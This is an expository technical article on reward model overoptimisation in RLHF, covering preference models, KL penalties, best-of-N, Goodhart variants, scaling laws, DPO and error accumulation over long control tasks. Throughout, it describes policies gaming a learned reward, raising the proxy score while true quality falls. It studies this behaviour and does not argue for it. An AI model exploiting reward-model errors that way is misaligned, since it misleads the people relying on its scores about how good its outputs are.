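# Reward model overoptimisation in policies learned from preferences: the effect of task length and required precision

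## How a policy is learned from preferences, and what overoptimisation is

Reward model overoptimisation is a failure of machine-learning systems that learn from human judgements. Training keeps raising the system's score on a learned measure of quality, but past some point its actual quality gets worse. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pieces of behaviour, a model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm uses that model's output as its reward. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where a hand-written function of the robot's sensor readings will often reward something other than what its owner meant. Early applications were control problems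 of this kind. Language models came later, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one of several stages in their training today.

### The training loop

A policy is the rule or model that chooses an action in each situation. For a language model, the action is text. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected return and takes the reward as given, such as the score in a video game. Christiano and colleagues replaced the given reward with human comparisons.

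The procedure runs in a loop. The policy acts in a physics simulator or an Atari game, and software records its behaviour and cuts the recordings into short clips. A person sees the clips in pairs and makes a preference comparison for each pair by picking the clip in which better things happen, calling a tie, or passing. A neural network, the reward model, is trained to give scores that reproduce the comparisons collected so far, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The changed policy behaves differently, which yields new clips to compare.

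Training required little human effort. Clips lasted one to two seconds (15 to 60 timesteps for the simulated robots and 25 for Atari, according to the appendices to the preprint of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017)), and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The robot tasks used 700 human comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, and people saw less than 1% of what the policy did. With this feedback, the policies came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, but results on the games were more mixed.

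The reward model has to be retrained on new comparisons throughout training, because the policy reaches situations that the early clips did not contain. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. The policy had maximised a reward model that captured only part of the game.

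### From comparisons to scores

The step from "this clip is better" to a number rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of clip A, and $R_B$ the same for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

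The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Suppose both clips last 25 steps and the reward model gives A an average of 0.04 more per step. The sums then differ by 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 3 in A's favour gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so confident mistakes change the network most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the predicted probability that the person picks A from 0.73 to 0.71.

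The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total scores. Adding the same constant to every total changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. The formula also constrains only the totals. Someone who prefers clip A has judged 25 steps at once, and the comparison doesn't show which of them led to the preference. But the policy trains on the scores of single steps, which no one has checked directly.

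### One score per answer, or one score per step

The arrangement is simpler for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

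The reward model here takes a prompt and its finished answer and returns a single number. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, point out that this treats the whole answer as one action, even though the model produces it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The episode ends once the answer is scored, and the next prompt does not depend on that answer. Reinforcement learning theory calls this a contextual bandit.

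A robot controller acts many times in an episode, and each action changes the situations in which the reward model has to score later ones. This cannot happen when the episode is a single answer. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a planner that runs a new search against a reward model at every control step. By default, it draws 256 candidate sequences of 20 actions, sums the learned reward over each, carries out the first action of a weighted average of the sequences, and then repeats the process from the robot's new state. Episodes lasted 200 steps for simulated walking robots and 150 for a simulated arm. For the arm, the reward model produces 768,000 step scores per episode, after being fitted to at most 2,000 comparisons.

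### Measuring how far the policy has moved

RLHF on a language model starts from a competent model, whereas Christiano and colleagues' robots started from random behaviour. When the starting policy is worth staying close to, it serves as the reference policy, the baseline for measuring how far optimisation has gone. Bakshi and Bose's reference policy is trained to imitate demonstrations or other recorded behaviour.

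The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For an optimised policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

that is, the average, over what the optimised policy now produces, of how much more probable that output has become. If the two policies agree, it is zero. If the reference policy gave some answer one time in ten and the optimised policy gives it every time, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.3 (the unit is the nat). Training commonly subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy pays for straying.

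Optimisation does not have to involve training. In best-of-N, the policy produces N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the resulting KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 0.19 for two candidates, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand, so divergence grows slowly as N increases. Gao and colleagues also caution against comparing KL figures across methods, since reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-N for a similar improvement.

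### What overoptimisation is

The true reward measures what actually matters, for instance whether a chatbot's answer leaves its users better off. No one can compute that, so experiments need a stand-in. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used the game's own score to check policies trained on a learned reward. A physics simulator can provide a similar check for robots. For language, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then scored the policies optimised against the smaller models with the gold model. This makes measurement easy, but the result describes how one learned model differs from another, and people may differ from both.

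Overoptimisation is the part of training or search in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report that both usually improve at first and then diverge. An inflated score alone is not overoptimisation. If the reward model predicts a gain of ten and the true gain is four, the optimisation still helped. Gao and colleagues connect the effect to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

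Overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, concerns a gap between two goals. The policy gets better at earning the reward model's score, but that score only approximates what people want. Overfitting is a different problem, though the two are easy to confuse. A reward model overfits when it memorises its training comparisons and does worse on new ones of the same kind. Researchers detect this with held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model orders as the labeller did. For language reward models, Coste and colleagues report values between 60% and 75%, which is also about how often human annotators agree with one another.

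A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still be a poor objective to optimise. Held-out comparisons come from the same pool of behaviour as the training comparisons, while the optimiser searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour outside that pool. Bakshi and Bose found that true return fell under harder search even with reward models whose held-out accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.97.

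They therefore look at a different quantity, the error spread, which is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidates the optimiser chooses among. If the reward model overrates all 256 plans by the same amount, the spread is zero and the choice does not change, but if it overrates only a few, the optimiser may well choose one of those.

### Horizon, precision and strategy

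Such errors might lead to losses in different ways in different tasks. The horizon is the number of successive decisions over which reward is summed. It is 200 for the walking robots in Bakshi and Bose and one for an InstructGPT answer of any length.

The narrower the range of actions that succeed at a task, the more precision the task requires. For example, according to the labellers' instructions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a simulated robot called Reacher should get a green dot on its arm as close as possible to a red dot. Only a small set of joint movements will put it there.

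In a strategy-heavy task, choices among clearly different options decide the outcome, and exact execution matters little. Chess is a nearly pure example, because the player picks a move from a list and it makes no difference whether the piece lands in the middle of its square.

Task length and required precision vary separately. A chess game is long but doesn't require precision. Putting a key into a lock takes a moment and tolerates almost no error. Tasks outside robotics can require precision too. A request for the product of two large numbers has a horizon of one and a single acceptable answer. A one-legged robot that must keep its balance for 200 steps has a task that is both long and precise. Familiar benchmarks can be hard to classify. Breakout, for example, depends mostly on getting the paddle under the ball in time, although Atari games may at first seem to be about strategy.

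The hypothesis is that, given equal reward-model error and equal optimisation, true return suffers more in long tasks of fine continuous control than in tasks decided by a few large choices. This is plausible because errors have more chances to add up over more steps, and a slight misjudgement of the best action can miss a narrow target. But errors of opposite sign may cancel over a long episode, a controller that observes the result of each action can correct some of its mistakes, and a single bad strategic choice can make the whole task fail.

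Existing measurements are not enough to test the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation with a horizon of one and 100,000 comparisons. Bakshi and Bose measured it over hundreds of steps, with a different optimiser and at most a few thousand comparisons, so any difference between their results could have several causes. There appears to be no controlled comparison of the two kinds of task. Such a comparison would have to match the error spread and the strength of optimisation, and vary only the horizon or the tolerance for error. If strategy-heavy tasks then lost as much true return as the other kind, the hypothesis would be wrong.

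## How selecting for a high score turns errors into losses

Suppose a system uses best-of-N to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is its true value plus an error. The true values and errors are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer picked at random then has an expected true value of 0.

The highest of 16 such draws averages 1.77, so selection with a perfect reward model would gain 1.77 on average. With the imperfect one, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of value and error add, and the winning score averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Value and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of the winning score is error. The true gain is therefore 1.25, about 71% of what a perfect reward model would achieve.

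Across all 16 answers the errors average zero. The winner's error averages 1.25 only because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates.

Larger errors shrink the gain further. If the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normal with mean zero, an answer with score $s$ has the expected true value

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X=s] = s\cdot\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

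where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of value and error. Gao and colleagues prove this and call the shrinkage regressional Goodhart. With an error standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the winning score is true value, and best-of-16 gains 0.56. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. In the original example, going from 16 to 1,000 candidates raises the true gain from 1.25 to 2.29. Errors of this kind waste part of the selection and never reverse it. Gao and colleagues' gold score did eventually fall, and they concluded that their reward models' errors must have been of some other kind.

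### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for a decline. Rank all the answers the policy might give to a prompt by their score, from $u=0$ at the bottom to $u=1$ at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at rank $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

As N grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the answers with the highest scores. At N = 64, nearly half of the weight lies on the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ can fall as N grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, answers with higher scores are worse on average.

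This happens, for example, when the reward model is less consistent about bad answers than about good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the case of problems whose answers are either correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more widely spread, best-of-N improves at first, and then its accuracy falls towards zero. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so the wider distribution eventually supplies the winner. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

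$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. The correct answer outscores the wrong one in 71% of pairs in the first case and 73% in the second, so held-out accuracy would hardly distinguish a reward model that fails at ten candidates from one that is safe at a thousand.

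Gui and colleagues treat the general case, where the reward model's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true reward. As the number of candidates grows, the selected answer's true reward approaches the level at which the spread is largest. If that level is below average, picking the highest-scoring of many candidates does worse than picking one at random. They saw this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In one of the cases where true reward fell, the reward model's overall rank accuracy was still 0.83.

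A reward model can also go wrong because selection favours outputs unlike those the model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the model may learn to reward length itself, and keep rewarding it at lengths where more text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main cause of the decline they measured.

### Heavy-tailed errors

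Errors that are independent of the true value can also bring the gain from selection back down, if extreme errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is. So if the errors have a heavy tail and the true values a much lighter one, an answer with an extreme score most likely has an extreme error and an ordinary true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the score required for selection rises, the expected true value of a selected answer returns to that of an unselected one.

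Gui and colleagues' results for true rewards with an upper limit put this next to the other cases:

| Reward model error | True reward of the selected answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true reward | Rises towards the best attainable |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises, then levels off below the best attainable |
| Student's t (heavy tails), independent | Can rise at first, but returns to the average of a random pick |
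| Normal, with the widest spread at low true reward | Can end below a random pick |

The true reward may take a very long time to return to average. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, it clearly declined within 512 candidates when errors came from a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

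Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is 1 in $t^3$, so the reference policy produces outputs with errors above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the average score rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. A policy can therefore reach any score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and its true reward need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors were standard normal, raising the probability of an error above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

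Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a better search might have found more extreme sequences.

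If reward model errors are light-tailed, then heavy tails do not explain Gao and colleagues' decline. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors and true values depend on each other: whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make the answer worse. They show how little dependence it takes to break the reassuring result for light tails. Let the true value be standard normal, and let the error be normal with standard deviation 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. But the highest scores now come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors, so the expected true value stops growing, however hard one selects. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0. It should be 1, because the normal errors still favour the top of the noisy range, but the conclusion is the same.)

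El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, a heavy-tailed error tends to be large where the goal is small. Optimisation then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so we can't predict the damage from the tail alone.

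### A bound on the damage

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit that holds for errors of any shape. Take N candidates, and let the optimiser choose candidate $i$ with probability $p_i$. The weight $w_i = Np_i$ compares this with a uniform choice: it is 1 for a candidate the optimiser treats neutrally, and N for one it always picks. Candidate $i$ has the true return $J_i$ and the error $e_i$, and $\bar e$ is the average error. The true gain over a uniform choice is

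$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)J_i$$

The apparent gain $\hat\Delta$ is the same sum with the score $J_i+e_i$ in place of $J_i$. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors, and since the terms $w_i-1$ sum to zero, subtracting $\bar e$ from every error changes nothing:

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. For the errors, that size is the error spread $\sigma_e$. For the weights, it is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(w_i-1)^2$, which measures how unevenly the optimiser chooses. Hence

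$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Picking the best of 16 answers gives the winner a weight of 16 and the others a weight of 0, so $\chi^2$ is 15 and its square root is 3.87. In the opening example, the error spread was about 1 and the gap between apparent and true gain was 1.25, far below the limit of 3.87. But errors with the same spread can reach that limit. If the reward model overrates the winner by 3.87 and underrates each of the other 15 answers by 0.26, an apparent gain of 2.50 is actually a loss of 1.37.

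Knowing only the error spread isn't enough to rule this out, and the guarantee gets worse as candidates are added. For the single best of N, the bound grows as $\sqrt{N-1}$, while the highest of N normal scores grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Gentler selection can still guarantee a gain if the error spread is smaller than the spread of the scores, and Bakshi and Bose base a search rule for robots on this. A bound in terms of KL divergence also holds if the tails of the errors are as thin as those of a normal distribution, but not if they are heavy.

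The bound contains neither the horizon nor the required precision. The gap equals $\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the correlation between weights and errors, which was 0.32 in the opening example. So if a single selection does more harm on tasks that demand precision than on strategic tasks with the same apparent gain, then on the precise tasks the errors must vary more between candidates, the optimiser must select harder, or the errors must correlate more strongly with the weights. A need for precision does not by itself imply any of these differences, and each can be measured.

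### Where the first gains come from

Bakshi and Bose also calculate how much true return the first bit of optimisation buys. Let the optimiser weight candidates in proportion to $e^{\eta \hat J}$, where $\hat J$ is the score and $\eta$ sets the strength of selection. For small $\eta$, the true return rises by $\eta$ times the covariance of true return and score, and the KL divergence from a uniform choice is $\eta^2/2$ times the variance of the score. Eliminating $\eta$ gives

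$$\Delta\approx\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_J\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of true return across the candidates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores and true returns. In the opening example, $\rho$ is 0.71, so the slope is 1, compared with 1.41 for a perfect reward model.

The result of optimisation therefore depends on how well the reward model ranks the candidates the optimiser is choosing between. In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, one reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own proposals, so searching with it could barely improve true return. The predicted slope was within 6% of the measured slope in eleven of thirteen settings.

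Once $\eta$ rises above its starting value, the correlation has to be recalculated with the current weights. Bakshi and Bose prove that the expected true return of a candidate drawn from those weights keeps rising with $\eta$ exactly as long as that correlation is positive. The expected true return starts to fall when the reward model no longer ranks the most heavily weighted candidates correctly, even if it still ranks the full set well.

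### The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues

People had often observed overoptimisation before 2022, but human labels were too expensive for careful measurement. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a gold reward model to provide the labels. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, holding out the rest. They then optimised against each reward model using best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The gold score has a standard deviation of 1, and the starting policy's average is 0.

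With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with a height of $\beta$ times that distance, and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

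Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold score then peaks at 1, at a distance of 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain is gone at 16 nats, which would take more than 20 million candidates. Best-of-N therefore rarely gets far beyond its peak in practice, whereas reinforcement learning isn't limited by the number of candidates.

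Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), which the formula predicted well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, which can't be right, and they say it probably fails near the starting point. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

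In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the reward model's own score rose roughly linearly with $d$. The paper interprets the difference between that slope and $\alpha$ as the loss to simple noise, and $\beta$ mostly as the effect of leaving the training distribution. These interpretations rest on a curve fit, and the two kinds of error were not measured separately.

The curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the reward model scored highest was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, which the reward model scored almost four times as high as the sponge, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

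Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit all sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for this. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the 2,000-comparison threshold may be specific to their setup, since other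 results inside OpenAI contradicted it.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy directly on the comparisons. Training raises the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy more for preferred answers than for rejected ones. The logarithm of this ratio works as an implicit reward.

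Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. Under all three methods, this win rate first rose and then fell as the policy was allowed to move further from the reference policy. With loose constraints, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

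Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. So the rise and fall appears under several training methods, but the exact form of the curve is not settled.

Model size had a stronger effect here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest one hardly deteriorated under IPO. This may be because the policy and the implicit reward are the same network in these methods, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons was again a poor predictor of the win rate, with no clear relationship between the two among models of the same size.

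### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the amount of data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each prompt makes a share $p$ of those answers relevant. Someone has M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

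$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can at best pick the highest of the 2pM, and the highest of that many normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. The first term is the most that any policy can gain by moving a distance K. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so gains scale roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

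This gives a rule of thumb for when to stop optimising. With 100,000 comparisons, letting the divergence exceed about 12 nats brings no benefit, even if every comparison is relevant to the prompt. It also implies that adding comparisons has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for M. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels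 were noisy. The fit with $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearly better than with $\log M$ only for the two larger reward models.

The formula describes how high the true reward can get but doesn't predict that it will fall. The theory assumes that the reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. A policy optimised against such scores stops improving once it has used all the information in the data, but it doesn't get worse. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors the trained network makes in addition to the uncertainty left by limited data.

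The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, and part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The experiment used no human labellers and did not train the policy. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the reference policy had already generated.

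## How reward errors add up over a long task

A robot that acts 200 times in an episode collects 200 scores from its reward model, and every one of them may be slightly wrong. Suppose that no score is off by more than $\epsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the learned return of any policy (its expected sum of scores, $\hat J$) then differs from its true return $J$ by at most $H\epsilon$. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest learned return. The regret is the true return that a user gives up by running $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$, and it splits into three parts:

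$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first and third brackets are each at most $H\epsilon$. The second is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. The regret is therefore at most $2H\epsilon$.

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the episode lasts 200 steps, the regret is at most 20, out of a possible return of 200. Regret can reach this limit. Suppose one gait earns a true reward of 0.55 per step and another earns 0.45. If the reward model scores the first 0.05 too low and the second 0.05 too high, both score 0.50. The optimiser may then choose the worse gait and lose 0.1 per step, or 20 per episode.

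Doubling the horizon doubles this loss. In a task that gives reward at every step, such as walking, it also doubles the return that a perfect policy could earn, so the bound does not imply a larger proportional loss in longer episodes. But if the only reward is 10 for reaching a goal, the best possible return stays at 10 however long the episode lasts. At 200 steps the bound on the loss is 20, so it does not rule out losing the entire return.

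The task length that matters here is the number of reward scores added together to get the return. A chess program may choose 40 moves in a game, but if its reward model scores only the final result, the return contains only one error.

### Errors that cancel and errors that the optimiser collects

Errors that are independent across steps and have mean zero add up more slowly than in the worst case, where every error has the most damaging sign. Their variances add, so if each error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum over $H$ steps has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt H$. Over 200 steps that is 0.71, compared with a total error of 10 if every score were 0.05 too high.

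This holds for behaviour that was not selected for its score. With selection, the total error depends on how often the optimiser can choose. The table gives the expected error in the highest-scoring behaviour when all options are equally good and their scores differ only because of errors.

| Error in the return over | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (standard deviation) | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
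| Picking the best-scoring of 256 whole episodes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Picking the best-scoring of 16 actions at every step | 4.4 | 17.7 | 71 |

When a single choice is made among whole episodes, the error is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.8 for 256 candidates), so it still grows as $\sqrt H$. When a choice is made at every step, each step adds the average error of the winning action, here 0.088, so the total grows as $H$. This follows from the same rule, because 16 options at each of $H$ steps make $16^H$ possible action sequences, and the highest of that many normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2H\log 16}$ standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation also grows as $\sqrt H$, so the product grows as $H$.

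Best-of-N sampling chooses once among a language model's answers, but Bakshi and Bose's planner searches again at each of the 200 control steps in an episode and can choose an overrated action at any of them.

The options in the table are equally good, so picking an overrated one inflates the score without losing any true return. If the true rewards of the 16 actions instead vary as much as the errors do, then by the best-of-16 calculation in the last section, the selected action gains 71% of what a perfect reward model would gain. At this scale the shortfall is 0.026 per step, or about 5 over 200 steps. The loss and the gain both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the loss stays at 29% of what a perfect reward model would gain.

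The assumption that errors are independent is also too optimistic. A reward model usually gives the same state the same score each time, so its error there repeats. If it overrates one crouching posture by 0.1, a robot that holds the posture for 200 steps collects 20 in excess reward. The errors do not cancel, and the optimiser needs to find only one such posture.

### Small changes to the policy add up too

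The policy's divergence from its reference policy also accumulates. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The responses follow the same rules under both policies, so they cancel when one divides one episode probability by the other. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{episodes})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

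Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 2 nats over 200 steps, about as much as picking the best of 19 complete episodes produces.

Suppose, for example, that a cart's position is the sum of its actions, and that the reference policy's actions are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the optimised policy shifts their mean by $0.14\sigma$, this gives the 0.01 nats per step, and an observer would hardly notice the shift in any one movement. After 200 steps, the shift has moved the cart an extra $28\sigma$ on average, which is twice the standard deviation of the reference policy's final position ($14\sigma$). The reference policy moves the cart that far or farther in about one episode in 44. After 800 steps, the average shift is four standard deviations, which the reference policy reaches in about one episode in 30,000.

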